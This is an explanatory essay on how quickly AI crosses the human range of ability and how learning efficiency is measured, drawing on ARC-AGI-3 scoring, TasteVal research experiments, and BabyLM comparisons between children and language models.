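Whether five years counts as fast depends on what Yudkowsky had predicted. In a 2008 debate, he forecast a local jump in capability on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". A former colleague who debated the concession had understood the view at the time to be that AI would go from almost useless to overpowering within days, weeks or months. Five years is clearly too slow by that standard. But the 2008 prediction was about AI that improves itself, and Yudkowsky's defenders say this stage hasn't come yet. They are right that the slow progress of models built by people can't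 refute a forecast about models that build their successors, though it does refute the idea that the human range is so narrow that ordinary engineering would cross it before anyone noticed.

People who discussed the concession offered two main explanations for the long crossing, and both keep the drawing more or less intact.

The first explanation is that language models learn by imitating human text. Pretraining takes a model from nothing to roughly the level of an ordinary person in a few months, because the internet is full of ordinary people's writing. Going further is slow because no equally large collection of brilliant writing exists. On this account, the delay comes from the supply of text and is not evidence of how far apart the village idiot and Einstein are. An AI built on different principles might still cross that distance very quickly.

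One objection to the theory is that progress didn't slow down after models reached a roughly human level. The time horizon, for instance, has grown at least as fast since then as it did while developers were rapidly scaling up pretraining. Supporters reply that their claim is instead that one training run brings a model up to the human level, while each step beyond it has needed new research.

The second explanation is that knowledge can substitute for intelligence. A model that has read nearly everything can match people on many tasks even if it isn't very clever, because it has seen so many ways of solving similar problems. Adding knowledge raises performance more slowly than adding intelligence would, so AI takes years to cross the human range. Supporters point out that a person improves much more than an AI does from playing a thousand games of chess or Go. Critics doubt that knowledge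 and intelligence can be separated. They suggest that intelligence may largely be a stock of methods for solving problems. They also note that people who are brilliant in one field are often foolish in another, which would be odd if they had a general ability that works everywhere.

### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Mathematics is a good test because a proof is either right or wrong and the top of the human range is very high. In the autumn of 2024, many people still argued that language models couldn't reason at all. In July 2025, two systems based on language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026, AI began to solve important open problems.

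AI therefore needed less than a year and a half to go from the level of the world's best school students to solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. Past progress in computer chess would have suggested a much longer wait. Professional play begins at a rating of roughly 2200, and a program that gains 43 points a year needs about 16 years to get from there to the top human level.

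How long AI took to cross the full human range in mathematics depends on where the crossing starts. It would be about 70 years if we count from when computers began doing arithmetic in the 1940s and proving simple theorems in the 1950s. It would be only about two years if we accept Yudkowsky's suggestion that GPT-4o was the first model at the village idiot's level. A fairer starting point may be around 2020, when language models could do some of the simple sums that almost every adult can do. The crossing then took about six years, which is close to Yudkowsky's 7% and far shorter than the decades that AI Impacts found for board games.

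When AI passes the top of the human range is uncertain too. In mathematics, AI has passed the best people on some open problems, but the best mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and build the theories that others use. Developers can try an AI on thousands of open problems and announce the ones it solves, while a person has time for only a few.

Even with these reservations, the result fits neither side's view well. For several years anyone could use an AI that was good at school mathematics and unreliable at anything harder. If the narrow-range argument were right, we shouldn't have seen this period of mediocre competence. But a forecaster who expected mathematics to take decades, as the board games did, would have overestimated the time by a factor of five or more.

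Progress this fast also weakens the explanation based on imitation, at least in its simple form, because human text doesn't contain proofs that no human has found. Mathematics may be a special case, because programs can often check the answers, so developers can train models by reinforcement learning instead of relying on what people have written. If so, AI should cross the human range more slowly in fields such as history or management, where programs can't check the answers. The explanation based on knowledge fits this progress better, since an AI that knows every published technique might solve some open problems by combining methods that no single person had learned.

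None of this settles how close the village idiot is to Einstein. A crossing time depends on the width of the range and on how fast AI is moving:

crossing time = width of the range / speed of progress

Small groups with slow computers did much of the work on chess, while some of the world's richest companies have applied their best models to mathematics. If the companies made progress ten times as fast, AI would cross a range as wide as that of chess in five years instead of 49. The human range in mathematics could therefore be wide and AI could still cross it quickly, much as Alexander's comparison with the hydrogen bomb suggests.

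This matters less for forecasting than for a theory of intelligence, because the forecast date depends only on how long the crossing takes. Board games are a poor guide to that time in fields where developers are now investing heavily and can check results automatically. In those fields, an AI that has just reached the level of a weak professional could plausibly pass the best people within a few years. Where progress depends on slow experiments or on opinions about quality, a longer crossing is still a reasonable guess.

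## What learning efficiency means and how it is measured

A learner is efficient if it reaches a given level of performance using little of some resource, such as practice games. AlphaGo played far more games before beating Lee Sedol than Lee could have played in a lifetime, but the result of their match doesn't reflect that difference.

Learning efficiency can be measured by the number of examples or actions a learner needs, or by the elapsed time, computation, energy or money it uses. Sample efficiency covers examples and actions, and describes how little experience a learner needs. The other measures also include the resources used to process that experience.

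Which unit matters depends on what is scarce. A hospital that has scans from only forty patients with a rare disease, and can't get more, needs a system that learns from few examples. For a robot that might break something on every attempt, the number of attempts matters most. A lab with a fixed number of chips cares about computation, and most customers see only the price.

### Fewer moves, higher bill

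Changing the unit of measurement can reverse a ranking of learning efficiency, as the games in ARC-AGI-3 show. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, so it learned the games about twice as efficiently as people when efficiency is measured in actions.

People were far more cost-efficient than Astra. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra's run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid participants $12.78 per attempt and another $5 for each game they finished. They finished only 42% of their attempts on the 25 public games, so each finished game cost about $35, about a ninth of Astra's cost per game. The 55 games in Astra's run are harder than the public ones, which raises the human cost, but people would have to fail about 23 of every 24 attempts to cost as much as Astra.

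The gap in energy is probably larger still. Even if electricity made up only 1% of Astra's $315, it would cost almost 5,000 times what ARC Prize calculated for running a participant's brain during one game.

The ranking reverses because ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game. A person can study the screen for ten minutes, or a model can write fifty pages of reasoning, without using an action. In its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that could be counted, and calls reducing them all to actions an "opinionated decision". There are good reasons to count actions, since doing so penalizes a program that blindly tries everything and works for both people and computers.

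But the unit doesn't count thinking, which can replace experience. In ARC Prize's standard setup, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 at its highest reasoning setting and 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning switched off. More reasoning about each move lowered the total cost of the run, probably because Astra wasted fewer moves.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, argued in the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence. A developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data, or by building the solution into the program. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its priors and its experience. Priors are what a learner brings to a task before practising it. In simplified form:

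intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the learner met in practice. Chollet measures priors and experience as shares of the information needed to solve the task. Suppose two learners become equally good at the same new game. One started with 10% of the information it needed, picked up another 30% from practice, and worked out the rest. The other started with 60% and picked up 20%. Their totals are 40% and 80%, so by this formula the first learner is twice as intelligent, even though it got more information from practice.

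Nobody can calculate these shares for a real person or model. The ARC puzzles avoid this problem by keeping the relevant priors small and roughly equal for everyone. The ARC Prize Foundation limits its games to "core knowledge", such as the ideas that objects persist, that things bounce and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions like green for "go". If everyone starts with the same relevant knowledge, the number of actions is a reasonable proxy for experience.

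That is only approximately true. Someone who grew up with video games knows to look for the object they control and expects later levels to build on earlier ones. The designers tried not to resemble existing games, but they couldn't remove participants' experience with them.

### Does evolution count as training?

The denominator of Chollet's formula raises a long-running dispute over when a learner's training begins. Children learn to talk from far less language than a chatbot reads, which makes the chatbot look like a very inefficient learner. Its defenders reply that the child had a head start. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that much of animals' behaviour is innate, so training a network from scratch corresponds to evolution and learning combined. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has compared pretraining to a crude version of evolution. On this view, the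 fair comparison starts after pretraining, when a pretrained model and an adult both meet something new.

One objection is that evolution can't have taught anyone chess or tax law, while pretraining covers both. Another is that evolution drew on an enormous amount of experience but can pass very little of it to a child through the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, which comes to less than one gigabyte. A language model with a trillion parameters takes up about a thousand gigabytes if each parameter needs one byte.

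Defenders can answer that a small inheritance may help a lot, since a few pages of code can describe an excellent learning rule. This is true, but by saying it they concede much of the critics' point. If people inherit a better learning rule, they are better learners, regardless of where the rule came from.

Chollet's formula helps here because it counts what the learner has at the start, however the learner got it. For a person, it counts only the part of their ancestors' experience that survives in them and helps with the task. Pretraining counts against a model whether we treat it as experience, with the blank network as the learner, or as a prior, with the pretrained model as the learner, because both terms are in the denominator. But only pretraining relevant to the task counts, so a model that has read a thousand guides to similar games deserves less credit for learning a new game than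 a model that has read only cookbooks.

The point from which learning is measured still matters for practical questions. An employer should measure from the model's first day at work, because someone else has already paid for pretraining and spread the cost over millions of users. A scientist who wants to know whether machines learn as well as brains should compare an untrained network with a newborn. A developer who wants AI to work in a field with few written records mainly needs to know how much pretraining on other subjects helps.

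The ARC Prize Foundation accepts general pretraining but tries to discount preparation aimed at its own test. Such preparation can raise scores greatly. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with software that a Duke University team had built around it, so much of the intelligence behind the higher score presumably came from the team. On another game, the model scored 0% both with and without the software.

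Preparation is also hard to detect. While solving one of the foundation's older puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the benchmark's colours, although the prompt didn't give the colour code or name the benchmark. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. A developer could go further and have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions.

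Conversely, a model can have little prior knowledge but a lot of practice. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. A model that small can't hold much general knowledge, so its score probably came from concentrated practice on puzzles.

### Fast and slow learners

ARC Prize's definition of AGI compares a system with human learners, but people also differ from one another as learners. How much they differ depends on what researchers measure.

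Koedinger and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.3 million answers from online courses in mathematics, science and languages. Before practising, students in the lower half of a course got about 55% of questions right and those in the upper half about 75%. But students improved at nearly the same rate, about 2.5 percentage points for each chance to practise a skill. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* describes the same pattern in more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students' initial knowledge varied widely, but their learning rate hardly depended on their preparation in mathematics.

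Gobet and Campitelli (2007) found that Argentine chess players who became masters had needed about 11,000 hours of practice on average. The fastest took about 3,000 hours and the slowest about 23,600, nearly eight times as long.

Both results can be right, partly because equal learning rates don't mean equal amounts of practice. Koedinger's team measured progress in log-odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Each practice opportunity added about 0.1, so

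opportunities needed = (ln(target odds) − ln(starting odds)) / 0.1

Two students who learn at the same rate can need different amounts of practice to reach 80% correct, which is odds of 4. A student who starts at 55% has odds of 1.22 and needs about 12 opportunities, while a student who starts at 75% has odds of 3 and needs about three. A teacher who counts exercises would conclude that the second student learns four times as fast.

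Small differences in learning rate can also lead to large differences in practice time over a long apprenticeship. Suppose a chess player's rating is 800 after the first hour and rises by a fixed amount each time their total practice doubles. A player who gains 120 points per doubling reaches master level, about 2200, after roughly 3,250 hours. One who gains 100 points per doubling needs about 16,400 hours. A 20% difference in learning rate becomes a fivefold difference in hours, which is most of the range that Gobet and Campitelli found. Real players don't follow such a neat curve, but most people improve more slowly as they get better.

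The settings differ as well. The online courses split each subject into small skills and corrected mistakes immediately, which may help weaker learners most. Chess players choose how to practise, and an hour of casual games teaches less than an hour with a good coach. They also had to estimate their past hours from memory. By contrast, statistical models like Koedinger's pull uncertain estimates for individuals towards the average, which may hide some real differences between students.

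A claim that AI learns as efficiently as a person needs a reference point, as a claim about performance does. An AI that needed the equivalent of 10,000 hours to master chess would be slightly more efficient than the average master but less than a third as efficient as the fastest.

### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning over a much shorter time, since the median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players have at most five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell, and they aren't told what any of these controls do. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the other 110 are private so that developers can't train on them.

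According to ARC Prize, its 458 participants showed that every game is solvable (the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants and 414 candidate games). As with the older puzzles, "solvable" means only that at least two people solved each game. The results for the public games show that far from everyone did.

| Game | Attempts | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
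| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 |

A typical attempt therefore failed, though often narrowly. In bp35, at least 10 of the 14 players completed six or more of the nine levels.

An AI's score for a level compares its actions with those of the human baseline:

level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count more, and an unfinished level earns nothing. A score of 62.7% could come from a system that failed to finish some levels, or from one that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline.

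### What the median is a median of

At first, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's result. In April 2026 ARC Prize replaced this with the median result among players who finished the level, mainly to reduce the effect of luck. In at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before a player had any way of knowing, so a tight baseline penalized everyone who guessed wrong. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level wouldn't spoil an excellent run. A system can therefore score 100% on a game even if it was slightly slower than the baseline on some levels.

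ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together added half a percentage point to scores. The changes could matter more for a system that finishes most levels. For example, if the second-best player took 40 actions and the median player took 60, an AI that took 60 would score 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

The "median" baseline is based only on the people who finish a level, so its rank among all players varies from level to level. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, when an even number of people finish, the baseline is the slower of the two in the middle. All ten players finished the game r11l, so the baseline on its last level is the sixth-best player, and an AI that matches it has outperformed four of the ten. Only four of ten players finished the game ft09, so the baseline there is the third-best player, and an AI that matches it has outperformed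 seven of the ten. In bp35, an AI that matches the baseline has outperformed 12 of 14 players.

The change in April made no difference on the hardest levels, because when only two or three people finish, the median finisher is still the second-best player. The test is therefore stricter on levels that most people can't finish than on levels that everyone can.

### Astra's two scores

GPT-6 Astra's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and stores what it remembers. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model sees only the notes it has written. OpenAI's adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter but with reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7%. Astra's lead over the human baseline on 96% of levels comes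 from a separate adapter run, which scored 98.6%.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July, before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping earlier reasoning and condensing the history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. Chollet replied, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that it is fair to use settings open to every customer but not software built for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

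Readers can still confuse scores from different harnesses. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Astra had the adapter. The gap is still large in the standard harness, at 62.7% against 7.8%, but much of the headline gap came from the memory.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human participants kept their memories between moves and didn't have to rely on notes alone. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize argues that a true AGI should cope with it. People might do badly if they had only their notes between moves, but nobody has tested this.

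Newer models have repeated Astra's result. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026, and Faisal reports how several models did in the standard harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Higher published score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The higher scores come from runs that used a provider's adapter, though ARC Prize's list doesn't give the setup for Claude Fable 5.2. In March 2026, no leading model had reached 1%. Many other models still score near zero. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, scored 0.42% on these games, although it scored 89% on the original ARC puzzles.

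ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency even after AI learned to finish the games. ARC Prize still doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games are much simpler than the real world. The games also end within minutes, so they can't show whether a model could learn a job over several months. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

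### Learning from experiments

Researchers learn by running experiments, which can take days and use expensive chips. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting data for pretraining. The model proposes an experiment, a separate AI agent writes the code and runs it, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. The model has up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and at most 120 hours in total. The coding agent is always the same, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer.

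Human experts worked under the same rules and with the same coding agent. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each problem, designing their experiments without AI help, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline is higher than a typical expert's performance but, with an average of three experts per problem, probably well below that of the best person in the field.

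The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed

Both figures refer to the same score, the lower of the two final scores. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it could match in about 17 hours what the best expert achieved in 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results varied widely between problems. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07.

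Measuring in money doesn't reverse the ranking here. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and an expert's run $9,123, mostly because experts earn far more for a week's work than ARC Prize's participants did for a few minutes of play. As in ARC-AGI-3, though, the main measure doesn't count thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, which was within the margin of error, and its total cost rose by 53%.

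Efficiency has also grown much faster than the quality of the final results. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months. These rates can differ because progress slows during a run. Suppose scores rise by the same amount each time the chip hours double. A model that gains 25% more than the expert from each doubling ends with a score only 25% higher, but it passes the expert's final score after 19 hours instead of 40. A forecaster could therefore report the same improvement as 25% or as a factor of two.

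Both sides got quick, reliable scores for every attempt, which was one way the problems suited AI. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the models' multipliers fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The strongest experts were also better at telling real improvements from noise. They measured early on how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

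Jaffe and Sherburn used another model to classify 540 AI solutions. None contained a component that was new to the research literature, and most adjusted or combined known methods. The same was true of the human experts' solutions, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something new.

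## Learning from language: children and language models

Children learn to talk from tens of millions of words, while large language models train on trillions. Researchers call this difference the data gap, and people often cite it as evidence that AI has poor sample efficiency. Language suits the comparison because researchers can count words for both kinds of learner, though deciding which words to count is harder than it sounds.

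### How large the gap is

An American child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. That is 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which they round up to 100 million. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, compare this with the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024.

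A token is a word or part of a word, and transcripts of conversations with children contain about two tokens per word. At that rate, Llama 3 was trained on about 7.5 trillion words, which is about how many 75,000 children combined hear while growing up. Developers often keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't calculate the gap this precisely for every new model.

Estimates of how much language children hear differ partly because researchers count different speech. Warstadt and colleagues include everything said within a child's hearing. If they counted only speech addressed to the child, the total could vary by a factor of ten or more between cultures and social groups.

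Estimates of how much language children hear also depend on which homes are sampled. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, uses transcripts from 42 children, who heard about 1,537 words an hour on average. With 12 waking hours a day, that makes 561,000 words a month and about 20 million by a child's third birthday. Some children hear far more than others: a child one standard deviation above the average hears 1.7 times as many words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, put the total at about 50 million words by age five, whereas the yearly figures from Warstadt and colleagues imply 10 to 35 million by that age.

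These disagreements amount to a factor of about five, while the gap itself is a factor of tens of thousands.

### Words as buckets

Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, suggests that the gap may exist because children learn more from each word they hear as they get older, and language models don't.

The argument builds on an older model of vocabulary growth. Each word is a bucket. Whenever a child hears the word, a drop falls into its bucket, and when the bucket is full the child knows the word. In Frank's version, the odds that a child says a particular word at age t are

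odds = c × t^κ

where c depends on how efficient the child is and how easy the word is. The exponent κ (kappa) measures acceleration. If κ is 1, all drops are the same size, so a child who has listened for twice as long has twice the odds of saying the word. If κ is larger, later drops are bigger. The table shows what this means for a word that half of a group of otherwise identical children say at 24 months.

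| Age | Share who say the word if κ = 1 | Share who say the word if κ = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 43% | 3% |
| 21 months | 47% | 17% |
| 24 months | 50% | 50% |
| 27 months | 53% | 80% |
| 30 months | 56% | 94% |

Frank fitted the model to 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, from three American datasets, one Norwegian and one Japanese. Their parents had marked the words their child said on a standard checklist at least three times. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. A model with κ fixed at 1 fitted much worse. It could match the data only by spreading the ages at which children learn the listed words from 5 months to 21 years.

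Frank uses "accelerating returns" to mean that an older child learns more from the same amount of talk. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may pick up "ibex" from a few mentions at the zoo.

Children vary a great deal in both parts of the formula. In the largest American dataset, κ averages 11.5 with a standard deviation of 3.2, so about two-thirds of children fall between 8 and 15. In Frank's model, 99.5% of children still have a κ above 1, though the exact figure for any one child is unreliable because most parents filled in the checklist only a few times. Children also differ in efficiency: at 18 months, a child one standard deviation above the average has roughly 5 to 15 times the average child's odds of saying a given word, depending on the dataset. The students in Koedinger's online courses, by contrast, started from different levels but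 improved at nearly the same rate.

### The same measurement on language models

For the comparison, Frank trained models with the 2019 GPT-2 design on 24 million words of English conversation with children, roughly as many words as a three-year-old has heard. The test measured the probability a model assigned to each of 609 words from the parents' checklist in the places where the word occurred. The rate at which this probability rose with more training text gives a κ for each word.

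The median was 1.16, so the models hardly accelerated. Repeated passes over the same text could have hidden an effect, so Frank also trained 180 separate models on amounts from half a million to 24 million words, and again found no acceleration. There was also none in an earlier study's results for four model designs trained on books and Wikipedia.

The κ values for children and models may not be directly comparable, because the children's were calculated for each child and the models' for each word. Frank therefore applied the models' calculation to the children's data. The children's raw values fell to between 6 and 10, because averaging over many children blurs each word's curve, and returned to between 10 and 14 after a correction for the blurring. With or without the correction, they are far above the models' values.

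The models' average error followed a simple curve:

error = floor + B / D^0.32

Here D is the number of words in the training text, B is a constant, and the floor is the error that no amount of text would remove. Each doubling of the text removes about 20% of the error above the floor, whether the model goes from 1 to 2 million words or from 12 to 24 million. For children, the share removed by each doubling grows with age.

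### What the exponent can and can't explain

Frank's exponent measures how learning changes with age, but children gain more than experience as they get older. Between the ages of one and three, their memory improves and they recognize words faster. A GPT-2 model, by contrast, stays the same size throughout training. If brain development causes most of the acceleration, children may be efficient because their brains become better at learning, and no teaching method would give a model the same advantage.

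Children also learn how to learn words. A child who knows "cup" and hears someone ask for the "whisk" can guess that the whisk is the unfamiliar object on the table. If this kind of inference causes most of the acceleration, a better training method might reproduce it. Frank's data can't separate the two causes. Recordings from four other studies show no clear change in the number of words children hear per hour as they grow, so hearing more speech is unlikely to explain the acceleration.

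The size of the exponent depends on the starting age used. Frank counts from birth. If babies learned nothing about words in their first ten months, the exponent at 24 months would be 7 instead of 12, still far above 1.

Frank lists other limits. Parents report what a child says, so part of the acceleration may come from children getting better at talking rather than at learning words. The models only had to predict words, which doesn't require speaking. The evidence is also a statistical fit, and nobody changed what children heard to see whether their learning sped up.

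The models were small and conventional, which matters most for drawing conclusions about AI in general. Larger models can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which is called in-context learning. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that this ability doesn't emerge reliably from 100 million words of training text. They cite earlier work that found the circuits behind it only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. So language models may also learn to learn, but only after training on more than ten times as many words as a child hears by age 13.

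### Training models on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests whether better methods can close the gap. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, and the organizers compare the models on the same tests. At first entrants could train on the text as many times as they liked, and the first winner made hundreds of passes through it. Since 2025 the limit has been ten passes, so a model can still train on a billion words in total, counting repeats.

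The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The human baseline comes from 20 paid adults who judged 335 pairs each. Individuals were correct about 90% of the time, and the group's combined answers were correct 96% of the time. Bazin and colleagues find that the best BabyLM design, GPT-BERT, scores 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. The higher score is about 4 points below that of individual adults and 10 points below that of the group.

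A better design helped more than extra text. GPT-BERT scored higher with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million (75%). GPT-2 trains only by predicting the next word, while GPT-BERT also trains by filling gaps in the middle of a sentence, where it can use the words on both sides. Part of the data gap between children and language models therefore comes from flaws in particular designs, which engineers can correct.

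The models do much worse on rare constructions. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", not the first. Children learn this although they hear few examples. Since the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky and others have taken such cases as evidence that people are born with constraints on grammar. Models trained on up to 50 million words barely beat guessing on question formation. Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM has neither refuted nor proved Chomsky's argument.

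Skills beyond grammar show a similar gap. Charpentier and colleagues report that some BabyLM entries match a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on BLiMP but trail both Llama and people on a set of language-understanding tasks. Another study from the same workshop found that models trained on 100 million words are much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, such as staying relevant.

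Several attempts to make training more like childhood have had disappointing results. Putting simple sentences before hard ones gave no consistent benefit. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on as much Wikipedia text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry trained on pictures and text beat the organizers' baselines, and that no entry that learned by interacting with a larger model beat the entries in the text-only category. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), models trained on dialogue and then on feedback scored at most 56% on BLiMP, compared with 72% for the baseline.

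These failures are weak evidence about whether sight and conversation help children. Only one model entered the picture category in 2025, and entrants had to use image data that the organizers had already processed, which may have held the models back. Chatbot feedback on an unfinished story is also a poor substitute for conversation with a parent who can see what the child is pointing at.

Progress in the 100-million-word category has slowed. In 2025 no entry had a higher overall average than GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which the organizers had retrained under the new limit. High scores also do not mean that a model processes language as people do. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports that both its own models and the baselines did poorly on the 2026 contest's tests comparing models with human behaviour.

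### One home at a time

BabyLM's text mixes film subtitles, books, Wikipedia and conversation, a combination no child hears. BabyView, a collection of recordings from cameras that young children wear at home, is closer to what a child hears. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families, first on each family's separately and then on all of them together.

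| Training text | Tokens | Grammar test | World knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family, on average | 142,000 | 55% | 50% |
| The largest family | 726,000 | 58% | 50% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67% | 50% |

Guessing gives 50% on both tests, so the models learned some grammar but no facts about the world that the tests could detect. Models trained on similar amounts of talk from different families had scores that differed by several points. The models' predictions explained which words children learn first no better than a simple count of how often each word occurs.

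In a follow-up with more recordings, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained one model for each of 16 children, using exactly 100,000 words per child. Every model predicted new speech from its own child's home better than speech from other homes. The advantage averaged 0.77 bits per word, equivalent to giving each word about 1.7 times the probability. About 95% of this advantage came from the 6% of test words that were missing from a model's training text, many of them probably names and household terms. The models differed much less in how much grammar they learned.

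Mixing several children's speech while keeping the total at 100,000 words made the models better at predicting speech from all the homes together but did not clearly improve their grammar. A repeat with 250,000 words was less conclusive.

At this scale, GPT-2 isn't a strong learner even by machine standards. A program that only counts sequences of up to five words predicted the BabyView speech better until GPT-2 had been trained on between 800,000 and 1.6 million words, or between 400,000 and 800,000 with better training settings. Frank estimates that a child hears 800,000 words in about six weeks.

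No model trained on speech from these homes learned like a child, so the transcripts alone probably don't explain how children learn language. But all the BabyView speech in the follow-up totaled 4.7 million words, or about eight months of listening, which is only a small part of childhood.

### Is the comparison fair?

A word count leaves out most of what a child experiences. A toddler who hears "cup" can often see one, grab it and find out what happens when it tips over. But a child also has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound, while a model receives text already divided into words. For reasons like these, *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) treats comparisons between human words and training tokens as rough order-of-magnitude estimates.

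The two learners also end up knowing different things. Llama 3's training text included dozens of languages, and 17% of it was computer code. No 13-year-old has learned nearly as many subjects, so it would be fairer to replace the factor of 75,000 with a comparison of how much text a model needs to match a child at what the child knows. BabyLM comes closest to making this comparison. At 100 million words, the best models approach an adult on ordinary grammar but remain well behind on rare constructions and conversation, and nobody has established how many more words they would need to catch up.

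A model also has to be trained only once. Every child has to hear the words for themselves, but a developer can copy a trained model as often as it likes. If copies of Llama 3 did the work of 750,000 people, the model would have used a tenth as many words per worker as people do. This is a strong reply if the question is what an AI workforce would cost. Copying doesn't help in a language or specialist field with few written records, because the developer lacks the text to train the first model.

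The strongest argument that children learn language more efficiently than models rests on comparing them after similar amounts of language, rather than the trillions of words used to train large models. Five-year-olds handle grammar much as adults do after hearing perhaps 50 million words, in a single pass. Models that read twice as many words, with ten passes through the text, still make mistakes that those children don't. Neither the range of subjects on the web nor the ease of copying can explain this difference.

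The best argument for the models is that a child who hears the same number of words also has eyes, hands, patient relatives and an inherited brain, whether or not one counts evolution as training. A system with none of these came within a few points of an adult on a broad grammar test. Model designs have also improved quickly, as GPT-BERT's lead over GPT-2 shows, so today's small models don't show the limit of what a machine could learn from 100 million words.

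Children very probably get more out of each word than language models do, but the factor of 75,000 is a bad estimate of how much more, because Llama 3 used much of its text to learn things that no child learns.

### Writing as stored experience

Children everywhere learn to speak without lessons, but Saldaña Ulloa stresses that writing is an invention about 5,000 years old that each new reader has to be taught. Its earliest known use was keeping accounts, and it also lets people pass on what they have learned to readers they will never meet.

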